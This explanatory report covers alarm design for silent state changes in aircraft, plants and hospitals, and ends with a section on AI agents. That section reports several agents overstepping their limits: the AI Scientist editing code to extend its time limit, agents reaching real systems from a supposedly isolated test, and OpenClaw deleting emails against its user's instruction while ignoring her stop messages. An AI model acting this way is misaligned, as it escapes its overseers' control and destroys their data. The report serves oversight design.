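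In its guidance on this rule, reproduced on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the FAA says manufacturers need not show a mode change that makes no operational difference, such as the autopilot going from capturing to tracking the radio beam that lines an aircraft up with the runway. They should clearly show changes that do make a difference, such as the change to altitude capture, a mode that may be brief but in which the pilot's inputs can have different effects. The aircraft at Bangalore was in a mode of this kind when an ordinary altitude entry unexpectedly put it into open descent.

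When an armed mode becomes active, the FAA recommends highlighting it for about ten seconds and using sound only in special cases. But it acknowledges that crews have sometimes missed changes shown only by a mode name, especially when they were busy. Manufacturers should therefore consider what would happen if the crew did not recognise a change, and add an alarm if the consequences justify one.

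The same guidance identifies several changes that deserve an alarm. If the autopilot loses the approach mode but stays engaged, the crew must know immediately. They should also get an alarm when the automation has to keep intervening to stop the aircraft flying too slowly or too fast. An autopilot near its limits calls for a "bark before bite" alarm. If the autopilot is designed to disengage then, the alarm has to come early enough for the pilot to take hold of the controls first. Functions that put the aircraft out of trim on purpose need only a status indication.

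The FAA has concluded that relying on the crew to watch airspeed is not an adequate safeguard while the automation is flying. In a memo on autopilot certification, the FAA said it had approved every earlier system on the premise that pilots would recognize a problem through their training and procedures, a dedicated failure indication, or natural cues such as a change in engine noise. It cited recent accidents and incidents as reasons to be cautious about that premise.

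Equipment makers already vary the signal according to whether the pilot or the automation caused the change. According to Garmin's *AFCS Aural Alerts* (2026), the autopilot disconnect alarm sounds once if the pilot disconnects the autopilot and continuously if the autopilot disconnects by itself. The autopilot is off in both cases, but a pilot who has just pressed the button already knows that. Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes a similar distinction for mode changes. An armed mode that becomes active appears in reversed colours for ten seconds, while a reversion caused by lost data flashes amber.

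### What the process industries require

Refineries and chemical plants manage alarms using ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, or its international counterpart, IEC 62682. According to the IEC standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), investigators of major incidents have often named ineffective alarm systems as a contributing factor.

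Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) quotes the ISA, which defines an alarm as a visible or audible signal that tells the operator about a malfunction, a process deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". According to the consultancy exida's *Alarm Management*, this definition excludes log entries, messages meant for engineers or managers, and signals that report a normal condition, such as a stopped pump or a closed valve.

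This definition is stricter than the FAA's because it requires that an alarm need a response. An advisory that needs no response from the crew would not qualify as an alarm in a refinery. The definition also excludes normal conditions, which is a bigger problem for silent state changes because many of the dangerous ones are normal for the machine. A closed valve is abnormal if the operator needs it open, and an autopilot without altitude hold is abnormal if the crew expects to stay at 2,000 feet. The definition works for mode changes only if designers judge "abnormal" by what the operator is trying to do.

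Engineers apply the definition in a review called rationalization. They first compare each proposed alarm with the site's written policy. According to the ISA, they then determine its setpoint, consequence, operator action, priority and class. The consultancy exida also lists the cause and the time available to respond. The inventory of state changes already contains the cause and the time to harm, so a designer has to add only what the operator should do and what happens if the operator doesn't do it. An alarm is not justified if nobody can name an action for the operator to take.

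An alarm's priority depends on the consequence of not responding and the time available to respond. Each site chooses its own categories, and the cut-offs below are only an example.

| Consequence if nobody responds | Under 5 minutes to respond | 5 to 30 minutes | Over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor loss | Low | Low | No alarm; a message will do |
| Serious damage | High | Medium | Low |
| Deaths | High | High | Medium |

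ISA-18.2 suggests that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If most alarms are high priority, the label does not help an operator decide what to deal with first.

The priority of some changes in the table shifts as time passes. On the Royal Majesty, the loss of satellite positions was a medium-priority problem in open sea, where the officers had hours to deal with it, and a high-priority one near the shoals. Under the FAA guide, an aircraft alarm may likewise need a higher level in some phases of flight.

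The time available also determines where to set an alarm on a measurement. Suppose a tank overflows at 100% full, its level rises by 1% a minute, and the operator needs ten minutes to find the cause and stop the flow. The alarm must sound by the time the tank is 90% full. Setting it at 85% gives the operator five extra minutes, but the alarm will also sometimes sound when the level would have stopped rising by itself.

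A mode change has no alarm threshold to set, but the designer faces a similar choice between an alarm on the change and an alarm on its effects. An alarm on the effects produces fewer unnecessary signals but leaves operators less time to respond. On Flight 401, an alarm on the loss of altitude hold would have given the crew about three more minutes than the chime that signaled the descent. It would also have sounded on other flights where a pilot leaned on the wheel and promptly corrected the mistake.

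### A short decision procedure

The aviation and process-industry tests can be combined into five questions about each change in the inventory.

1. Does the change affect what the operator should do, or what the operator's next input will do? If it does neither, log it.
2. Can this operator do something useful before harm follows? If not, an alarm will only announce the harm. The designer should remove the mode, make the system stop safely or send the signal to someone who can act.
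3. How likely is the operator to notice in time without an alarm? If a clearer display would make that likely enough for the harm involved, improve the display and stop there.
4. How bad is the harm, and how long does the operator have? The answers set the priority.
5. How many alarms would this trigger raise, and what share of them would be true? If there are too many, add conditions to the trigger, combine it with related alarms, or trigger it on the effect.

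Here is what the questions give for changes already described.

| Change | Useful action | Noticed without an alarm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot goes from capturing the runway beam to tracking it | None needed | Does not matter | Log it |
| Aircraft levels off at the altitude the pilot selected | Check that it has done so | Often, because the pilot knows when to look | Highlight the new mode |
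| Flight 401 loses altitude hold | Re-engage it within about five minutes | No | Alarm if no pilot selected the new mode |
| Royal Majesty's GPS receiver starts dead reckoning | Repair the cable or use Loran-C, within hours | No | Alarm, with higher priority near land |
| Asiana 214's autothrottle enters HOLD | Add power if the speed falls too low | Perhaps, but not understood | Alarm on low speed, earlier than the existing one |
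| MCAS acts on a false sensor reading | Switch off the electric trim, if the crew knows to | Movement noticed, cause not | Redesign, with an alarm as a backup |

The third question is the easiest to get wrong, because people who know the system find its displays clear. Designers should base the chance of noticing on measurements of operators, or on an estimate like the one that uses looks per minute, rather than on their own opinion.

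The fifth question often leads to an inhibit, a rule that stops an alarm from sounding in certain conditions. The FAA guide recommends an inhibit if the alarm could dangerously distract the crew, if it would give them information they don't need, or if a single higher-level alarm could replace several that have the same cause. Eastern's amber altitude light had an inhibit below 2,500 feet. Today the FAA would expect the manufacturer to use analysis and tests to document that such an inhibit does not harm safety. For Eastern's light, the analysis would have to cover an aircraft circling at 2,000 feet while its crew is unsure whether the landing gear is down.

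Crews can also inhibit alarms by hand, and the FAA wants the flight deck to show this clearly for as long as the inhibit lasts. The Royal Majesty's officers in effect inhibited their depth alarm when they set it to zero in port. If the bridge had displayed a reminder that the alarm was off, someone might have restored it at sea.

### Why an alarm for every change fails

If every change raised an alarm, operators would get too many alarms to decide which ones matter. The 737 crews who flew a simulator from Amsterdam to London had about 43 mode changes on each flight of roughly an hour.

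ISA-18.2 treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about twelve as the most one can manage. An alarm on every mode change would give a crew between three and four times that maximum, before counting the aircraft's other alarms. The limits are rules of thumb for control rooms, where an alarm may take several minutes to resolve, while a pilot can confirm a mode in a second or two. Even so, the alarms would interrupt the crew about every 84 seconds on average, and they would cluster on the approach, when interruptions do the most harm.

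At the limit of twelve alarms an hour, an operator who spends five minutes on each has no time left for anything else. Alarms also arrive in bursts, so ISA-18.2 separately defines an alarm flood, which begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms* warns that during a flood, operators can no longer pick out the important alarms from duplicates and irrelevant ones.

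One of the best-documented alarm floods came before the explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to keep one of its units running. A control valve had shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind the valve and reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The explosion injured 26 people, none seriously, and caused about £48 million in damage.

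Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. This was about 25 times the current ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood. The operators also could not sort the alarms by priority, because 87% of the plant's 2,040 alarms were set to high. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the excessive number of alarms and the lack of a process overview in the control panel graphics among the reasons that the operators responded less effectively.

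The change in the valve's position was silent because the display misreported it, and the hundreds of alarms did not reveal it. A few underlying problems cause most of the alarms in an alarm flood, so adding alarms for more of their consequences would have made the cause harder to find. An alarm that compared the valve's commanded position with the flow through it would have been more useful, especially if it had sounded hours earlier, before the alarm flood.

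Hospitals have a similar problem. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms for 461 patients. Most were text messages, but 187 a day for each bed were audible. A nurse looking after two beds would have heard about 16 an hour. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms that warned of abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

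### Rare dangers and false alarms

Most of those heart monitors were not especially inaccurate. When a dangerous condition is rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms.

Suppose a system examines 100,000 events a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If its detector raises an alarm on 90% of the dangerous events and 1% of the harmless ones, it will produce 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day.

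The share of alarms that are true is the positive predictive value. If p is the share of events that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous events that raise an alarm and f the share of harmless events that do, then

positive predictive value = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here, 0.9% of alarms are true. For half of them to be true while still catching 90% of the dangerous events, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on fewer than one in 11,000 harmless events.

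The designer can usually reduce false alarms by making the threshold stricter, but a stricter threshold also misses more dangerous events. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the dangerous events and raises an alarm on 0.01% of the harmless ones. The table also shows the time needed to review the alarms, assuming a person spends five minutes on each.

| Per day | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
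|---|---|---|
| Dangerous events caught | 9 | 6 |
| Dangerous events missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| Total alarms | 1,009 | 16 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Review time | 84 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |

The loose threshold would keep more than ten reviewers busy for a full eight-hour shift without a break. It catches three more of the dangerous events than the strict threshold does, but takes about 83 more hours of work, or 28 hours for each extra event. That may be worthwhile if a missed event can kill someone, but only if enough reviewers are available.

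One reviewer can check 96 alarms in an eight-hour day. A random 96 of the 1,009 alarms from the loose threshold would include, on average, fewer than one of the nine true ones. The same reviewer could check every alarm from the strict threshold early in the shift and find all six dangerous events among them. The loose threshold would lead to more dangerous events being found only if the site could pay for more than about 56 hours of review a day.

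Even a full staff would probably miss some of the nine true alarms from the loose threshold, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues measured miss rates of 30% for rare targets and 7% for common ones. At those rates, reviewers would recognise about 6.3 of the nine, and 5.6 of the six from the strict threshold. The advantage of the loose threshold would shrink from three events to less than one. Reviewing alarms differs from searching a cluttered image, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

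A detector that scores each event allows a compromise. The 16 highest-scoring events can raise an alarm, and the other 993 can go into a queue that people review as time permits. This is close to the FAA's distinction between a caution and an advisory. The compromise suits only dangers that develop slowly, because people may not reach the three true cases in the queue for days.

Better conditions on the trigger can help more than either threshold. Suppose the operator commanded 90% of the harmless events, and the designer can exclude those without excluding any dangerous ones. With the loose threshold, the detector still catches 9 dangerous events but raises about 109 alarms, which take nine hours to review. This is why the inventory records who commands each change. The designer still needs to check that operators never command the dangerous events, because the pilot of Asiana 214 selected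 flight level change himself.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

These calculations treat the operator's behaviour as fixed, but people adapt to an alarm system as they use it. The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent, assuming nothing is wrong. False alarms should reduce compliance, and missed events should reduce reliance.

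Whether operators should ignore an alarm or rely on its silence depends on the system. Ignoring an alarm that is almost always false may be sensible, and so is leaving a display unchecked when its alarm almost never misses a problem. The Royal Majesty's officers relied on the silence of their position alarm, which would have been reasonable if a broken cable had not disabled it.

Adding an alarm can reduce the chance of detection if operators rely on it and stop checking for themselves. Suppose operators notice a silent change in time 45% of the time, the more optimistic figure in the worked estimate for a change that leads to harm in ten minutes. The designer adds an alarm that catches 60% of these changes. If operators keep checking as before, and the alarm's misses are unrelated to theirs, detection rises to 78%. If they stop checking, it rises only to 60%. If the alarm catches only 40%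 and operators stop checking, detection falls from 45% to 40%. A designer who adds an alarm should therefore tell operators what it does not cover.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while watching for system failures with the help of an automated alarm, which tended to give false alarms for some students and miss failures for others. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, as Meyer's distinction predicts. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did.

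A plausible reason is that an operator notices every false alarm but may never learn of a miss. After enough false alarms, people may conclude that the system is generally poor and stop trusting it even when no alarm sounds. This does not mean that designers should always prefer misses. The students only lost points for a missed failure, but a missed failure on an aircraft can destroy it. The experiment also compared error rates that the researchers had chosen.

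The FAA guide warns that frequent false alarms lower a crew's confidence in the alarms and may lead them to ignore a real one. It gives no data for this "cry-wolf effect", but a study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) offers some support. Nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly to alarms when they had heard more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. However, nurses who hear many alarms may also be busier, which could explain their slower responses.

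The clearest evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alarms that had warned US controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Forty-five percent were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alarms left more alarms unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored more true alarms or responded more slowly. Controllers had often already turned one of the aircraft before the alarm sounded.

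Those controllers could see both aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alarm for themselves. Nurses seem to make similar judgements when an alarm gives them enough information. In a later study (2017), Bonafide and colleagues used video to time responses to monitor alarms in the same hospital. Only 0.5% of the 11,745 alarms needed action, which ought to make nurses very likely to ignore them. The nurses had learned to discount most alarms, typically taking about ten minutes to respond, but they took only about one minute when the alarm indicated a potentially lethal heart rhythm.

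A high share of false alarms is therefore more dangerous when true and false ones look alike and the operator has no quick way to check. The controller who doubted the 900-foot reading for Flight 401 could have checked it quickly by asking the crew for their altitude, but he did not.

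## Choosing the form of the signal

The five questions for judging a change determine whether it calls for a log entry, a highlight, an alarm or a redesign, but they don't determine the form of the signal. A highlight can last ten seconds or until someone clears it, and an alarm can be a light, a tone, a spoken phrase or a vibration on the wrist. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* describes three requirements that David Woods proposed in 1995 for signals that guide attention without seizing it. Operators should be able to pick up the signal while working, get some idea of what it means, and judge it without turning to look. An ordinary mode name meets none of these requirements, because a pilot has to look straight at it to read it.

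### Why pilots miss the green box

The green box around a new mode name is meant to attract the eye by appearing suddenly. This is reasonable because people are good at detecting movement and changes in brightness at the edge of their vision. But the box appears on a screen where speed and altitude figures are already moving and much of the text is already green.

Mark Nikolic, James Orr and Nadine Sarter published a study of this problem in 2004. In an earlier account of the research, Sarter reports that people detected significantly fewer new items when the background was moving and contained objects of a similar colour. She adds that most indications on modern flight decks appear against such a background. *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* describes a computer model that reproduced how similar colours, moving clutter and distance from the point of gaze affect how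 often people miss an alert.

These effects are stronger when people don't expect an alert. In *Great expectations*, Steelman, McCarley and Wickens (2013) had participants do a manual tracking task while watching for alerts at the side. Participants missed more alerts in places where alerts seldom appeared, and clutter and distance did more harm there. A highlight will therefore probably work worst in a long, quiet cruise, when the pilot has no reason to expect a new mode.

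The box also disappears too soon to help a pilot who doesn't notice it appear. Suppose a pilot looks at the annunciator at random, once every five minutes on average. The chance that the pilot looks during the ten seconds the box is visible is 1 − e^(−10/300), or about 3%. For a pilot who looks every 30 seconds on average, the chance is only 28%. If the box stayed for ten minutes, the chance for the pilot who looks every five minutes would rise to 86%.

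Longer highlights on every mode change would soon lose their value. On the simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, modes changed so often that if each change were boxed for ten minutes, the annunciator would almost always show a box. A lasting highlight suits changes that nobody commanded, and it should stay until someone clears it or the mode changes back.

Designers can use a model to compare highlights before building them. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) tested an extended version of the SEEV model against a simulator study of how pilots noticed new mode indications. Across the study's conditions, predicted and actual results correlated above 0.95 for both speed and accuracy. The model therefore ranked the conditions well, but its predicted miss rates could still be consistently too high or too low.

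### Signals at the edge of vision and on the skin

Two experiments tested whether pilots notice uncommanded mode changes better when they can perceive the signal without looking directly at it. In both, instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner. Their flying duties ranged from none, with the autopilot on, to managing the automation, which was demanding. They also had to detect mode changes that the experimenters triggered and other events, such as traffic. These other events sometimes coincided with a mode change.

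Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, compared the standard annunciator with a more conspicuous version and with a strip along the bottom of both monitors. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster with either alternative than with the standard annunciator, and neither alternative interfered more with their other visual tasks.

Sklar and Sarter (1999), in *Good vibrations*, put small vibrating devices on pilots' wrists. Some pilots had only the vibration, while others also had the standard annunciator. Both groups detected more changes and responded faster than pilots who had the annunciator alone, and the vibration did not disturb their visual tasks.

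Touch had its largest advantage when pilots were busiest. According to Sarter, pilots who were managing the automation detected nearly every change they felt on the wrist, while those with the peripheral displays still missed many. Clutter on a screen does not mask a vibration, and stress does not narrow the sense of touch as it can narrow the field of view. The icing experiment fits this pattern, because nearly all the pilots with a hand on the moving control column noticed the problem before the stall.

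All these pilots knew that mode changes were coming and that they had to report them. The experimenters presented 576 changes to the pilots with peripheral displays and 168 to those with vibration. A pilot who felt such a vibration once a year would probably be less likely to notice it. Sarter also cites evidence that people detect a signal more readily in the sense where they expect it, and less readily in the others.

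The experiments also tested whether pilots could tell two kinds of mode change apart. The peripheral displays used a different colour for each, and the vibration came on the inner or the outer side of the wrist. Pilots misidentified one of the 576 visual signals and seven of the 168 vibrations, or about 4%. (The visual figure is slightly flattering, since pilots could not misidentify a change that they had missed.)

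An airliner has about 25 modes, far more than two meanings can cover, and vibrating points become harder to tell apart as their number grows. In a laboratory test with vibrators around the head, people located the right one 93% of the time with six vibrators but only 47% with twelve. Designers should therefore use vibration to make the operator look at the display, and use the display to show what changed.

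### Sound and what it interrupts

Sound also reaches people who are looking elsewhere, and they do not have to wear anything. In his review *Cockpit Automation and Mode Confusion*, Spencer (2000), a US Air Force pilot, argues for using sound to alert pilots to mode errors. He says it should come early enough to be useful, seem to come from the right direction and give the pilot some guidance about the problem.

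Spencer's own evidence shows why a simple tone may not be enough. He cites a NASA analysis of 500 incident reports, in which the most common problem was straying from the assigned altitude. In aircraft with modern displays, air traffic controllers detected half of these deviations, while the altitude alarm prompted only 10% of the crews' recoveries. These figures understate how well the alarm works, because a crew that hears it and levels off in time has nothing to report. Still, many crews strayed far from their assigned altitude in aircraft with an audible altitude alarm, as the crew of Flight 401 did.

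One problem with a tone is that it can mean several things. Peter Kearney and colleagues found in 2016 that air traffic controllers reacted faster to an alert that identified the event than to a plain sound that their system used for several kinds of event. A voice saying "altitude hold off" would have given the crew of Flight 401 far more information than a half-second chime.

Speech has its own drawbacks on a flight deck, where pilots must also listen to the radio and to each other. Kara Latorella found in 1999 that people took longer to acknowledge an interruption while listening to something than while looking at something. Listeners who turn away from a radio clearance can't go back to it the way they could with text. Professional pilots strongly opposed announcing mode changes by sound when Cranfield University researchers asked them about it.

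Alarms can also harm the work they interrupt. In four experiments, Colcombe had people do a tracking or memory task while an alarm on a cockpit traffic display interrupted them. They did worse on the interrupted task as false alarms increased. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, which tested student pilots on similar tasks, reports instead that their tracking improved with more false alarms, but that they complied with the alarm less.

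The two results may be compatible. An alarm takes people's attention until they start ignoring it, and then it no longer protects them. Either way, a frequent sound is a poor way to signal a change that rarely matters.

Designers can reduce this drawback by varying the signal with the likelihood of a failure, so that the operator hears whether one is possible, probable or certain. Sarter reports that under high workload this helps operators decide when to interrupt their current task. The student pilots, however, did no better with three levels of alarm than with two. A designer should probably start with two levels and add another only if operators would respond to it differently.

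There is firmer evidence for signals that combine senses. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched for targets on several screens with the help of a sound, a vibration, both or neither. Those who had both did significantly better than those who had neither. This supports the FAA's rule that warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, although it is easier to search for a target you know is there than to notice an unexpected change.

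### Putting the mode beside the value it controls

A pilot who wants to know whether the automation is controlling airspeed on a Boeing 777 may have to read several labels. The autothrottle can be engaged without controlling speed, as in HOLD mode. The autopilot may then be controlling speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the pilot must check the vertical mode and whether the autopilot is on. These labels are all at the top of the main display, away from the airspeed reading.

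Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance*, tested a simple alternative at Cranfield. They kept the mode names but drew a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. A pilot who checks the airspeed also sees whether the automation is controlling it.

Twenty people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flight experience watched a recorded approach to London Gatwick on the standard display and on the modified one. They had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change on the annunciator. The mode changes came in an unusual order to make them hard to predict.

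Participants called out an average of 3.5 mode changes on the standard display and 4.8 with the green borders. The scenario contained six changes if one counts each label separately, so detection rose from about 58% to 80%. Participants also made shorter fixations and rated the mental demand lower, at 51 out of 100 instead of 58. (The paper reports a 2.3% probability of so large a difference in call-outs arising by chance, but its test statistic implies a far smaller one.)

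The 58% is close to what the earlier eye-tracking studies would suggest, even though these participants were told to watch for changes. But they were watching a video and had no aircraft to manage. They also only had to report that a label had changed, so the result does not show that they understood the new mode any better.

An earlier Cranfield trial of the borders, which used five scenarios with 12 pilots and eight aerospace professionals, also found shorter fixations and lower workload. The standard display worked quite well when participants had little to do, and the borders helped most when they were busy. The pilots adapted to the borders less readily than the aerospace professionals did, probably because they had years of practice with the old layout.

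The borders could help a pilot who doesn't know what a mode label means, which an alarm cannot do. On Asiana 214, the airspeed would have had no border, so the pilot could have learned that nothing was controlling the speed even without knowing what HOLD means. However, a vanishing border is also a silent change, and probably less noticeable than one that appears. An amber mark that appears when the automation stops controlling the speed would be a better signal.

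Adding conspicuous marks where pilots already look can also make them miss other things. In the pooled simulator studies that Wickens and colleagues analysed, pilots with a head-up display, which projects flight data onto the view through the windscreen, missed 36% of unexpected events outside, compared with 27% for pilots without one. Li and colleagues warn that their borders must not distract pilots from less conspicuous information.

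### Lists and replays for people who were away

An operator who is out of the room misses any highlight or tone that ends before they return. They can then only compare the display with their memory of it.

Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John studied this problem on displays for naval air defence, where the operator watches many aircraft on a map. They developed CHEX, short for "change history explicit", which detects changes automatically and lists them in a table beside the map. In 2005 they and Daniel Manes compared the list with a replay, which showed the missed period again at high speed. People liked the replay but it helped them little, whereas the list helped them recover much faster. An operator can miss the important change in the replay too, and has to watch it while the real situation moves on.

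A list can replace an alarm if a change takes longer to cause harm than the operator's longest likely absence plus the time needed to read the list and act. Suppose an operator may be away for 30 minutes, takes two minutes to read the list and needs eight more to fix the problem. The list is enough for changes that take more than 40 minutes to cause harm. If a change causes harm sooner, a signal has to go to the operator or to someone else who can act.

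The Royal Majesty ran aground about 33 hours after it lost its satellite position, and the officers on watch changed many times in between. A list with the entry "satellite position lost" would have given them ample time to respond if someone had read it. Since the officers had overlooked "DR" on the display, the ship would also have needed a rule that the incoming and outgoing officers go through the list together. A list would not have helped on Flight 401, because the captain and first officer had less than five minutes and stayed in their seats throughout, with no handover at which to review it.

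The designer should also set an alarm to sound if nobody opens the list while there is still time to act. The list should show the most harmful changes first, because an operator who returns to 40 entries in chronological order may stop reading before the one that matters. A log of changes omits any change that failed to occur, such as the switch to navigation mode on Korean Air Lines 007. To report such a change, the software needs a record of what should have happened and by when.

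### Acknowledgements and call-outs

A signal that continues until the operator responds cannot end before the operator notices it. The designer can also have the system call a colleague if nobody responds within a set time.

A signal that demands acknowledgement interrupts operators at a moment they did not choose. When Daniel McFarlane compared ways of interrupting people in 1999, he found that people who had to respond immediately did so promptly but made more errors in the work they had left. When they could choose the moment, they worked more accurately but sometimes dealt with the interruption late. It is therefore reasonable to demand acknowledgement when harm is minutes away, but doing so is a nuisance when harm is hours away.

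An acknowledgement proves only that someone pressed a button, which people can do without thinking. On British trains, a horn sounds in the cab as the train approaches a yellow or red signal, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button. The horn is the same for both colours, and drivers on busy lines cancel it many times a day. In 1999 a driver acknowledged the horn at a red signal near Ladbroke Grove in London and kept going. His train collided with another, and 31 people died.

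Operators are less likely to acknowledge a signal out of habit if it is rare, sounds different from harmless signals and requires a response that depends on its content. For example, a pilot might have to choose between restoring altitude hold and accepting its loss. Making that choice takes a second or two longer than pressing "OK", which is another reason to reserve such signals for the few changes that warrant them.

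Spoken call-outs fail in a similar way, since pilots in the Boeing 737 study made most of them before looking at the annunciator. They work better when the procedure makes the operator look first. Japanese railway workers point at a signal or gauge and say aloud what it shows. In a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute, this reduced errors on a simple task by almost 85%. A real flight deck has more distractions than that experiment. Pointing can also become a habit, but it is harder to point at a label without seeing it than to recite the expected mode.

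### Matching the signal to the situation

The table below is for changes already judged to need more than a log entry. Its recommendations are judgements based on these experiments, none of which compared all the forms of signal on the same change. A designer should choose the column for the worst situation the operator is likely to be in, because that situation can change without warning. The crew of Flight 401 went from watching their instruments to being busy when one light failed to come on.

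| Time to harm | Operator is watching the display | Operator is nearby but busy | Operator is away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A flashing mark on the affected value, with a sound or vibration | A vibration or distinctive sound, with a spoken phrase | No signal is fast enough; the system must make itself safe |
| Minutes | A highlight beside the affected value until someone clears it | A vibration or sound, then a highlight that stays | A call to a device the operator carries, repeated until acknowledged, then a call to a colleague |
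| About an hour | Changed text with a lasting highlight | A lasting highlight, with a sound if nobody clears it in time | A list on return, if the absence is short enough; otherwise a call |
| Many hours | Changed text and an entry in the list | An entry in the list for the next routine check | A list that both people read at handover, with an alarm if nobody opens it in time |

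## What changes silently in AI agents and what their overseers watch

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a command line. Its overseer sets a goal, turns to other work and comes back to check, much as a pilot does with an autopilot. Like autopilots, agents have modes. Most coding agents can either ask before they run a risky command or run it without asking, so an agent told to tidy up a folder may delete files without checking with the overseer first, depending on the mode.

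### An inventory for agents

An inventory for an agent should cover at least the five changes in this table. The third column describes common designs, though products differ, and the times are rough judgements.

| Change of state | What causes it | What the overseer's screen normally shows | How soon harm could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider substitutes or updates the model | A decision, an automatic rule or a fault at the provider | The name of the product, or of the model the user chose | From the next answer, or never |
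| Earlier instructions drop out of a long context | The agent's software condenses the context when it fills up | At most a line recording that it did so | Seconds, if the instruction was holding the agent back |
| Permissions or network access widen | The overseer, a colleague or the agent changes a setting | Fewer requests for approval | When the agent uses the new access |
| Sub-agents start | The agent hands parts of its task to other agents | A line for each part, with the sub-agents' own steps folded away | Minutes |
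| A supposedly isolated test reaches real systems | A wrong configuration, or an agent that finds a way out | Ordinary commands and responses | Seconds |

An overseer who clicks "always allow" changes the agent's permissions deliberately, but an hour later the only sign of the change is the absence of a permission prompt. The overseer has to remember the click, as the driver on the exit ramp had to remember his cruise control.

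Agents can also try to loosen their own limits. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

The change in the last row is probably the hardest to see on a screen, because a real server and a simulated one can return identical text. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

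### When the provider changes the model

In September 2025, people who had selected OpenAI's GPT-4o model in ChatGPT noticed that some replies came from a different model. OpenAI had announced at the start of the month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. After users complained, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models for individual messages within a chat. He added that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

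The policy was public, but users had to find out for themselves whether it applied to a particular reply. An indication that appears only on request is weaker than a changed word on a display, because people who suspect nothing will not ask. ChatGPT was answering questions in these chats rather than carrying out tasks, but a provider can switch the model behind an agent in the same way.

Sometimes the provider does not know about the change either. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes such a case. From 5 August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer contexts, and the answers were worse. Less than 1% of requests were affected at first, but a routine traffic adjustment raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code in that period had at least one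 message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic began rolling out a fix on 4 September. A status display would not have warned users in the meantime, because it would have shown the model that Anthropic believed it was serving.

A provider can also change a default on purpose. To shorten waiting times, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium in March 2026. It restored the high setting in April after users complained (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

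Some overseers do not know which model their agent started with. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that another team had set up the agent and had probably picked the model. That developer would have no baseline for noticing if the model was replaced.

### The inbox that OpenClaw emptied

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she had connected to her email. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It trashed or archived hundreds of emails without asking.

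The programmer Simon Willison quotes her explanation. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction."

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, including the overseer's instructions, the agent's own steps and every email it has read. When the text reaches that limit, the software replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the loss of detail to that in a compressed photograph. Compaction can remove an instruction typed into the chat, whereas a rule in the agent's separate memory file effectively survives.

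Yue noticed what the agent was doing but could not stop it from her phone. A screenshot that Willison describes shows her messages from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". Between her messages, the agent keeps issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She had to run to the computer and shut down the processes. According to Tom's Hardware, readers later told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Neither stop message in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

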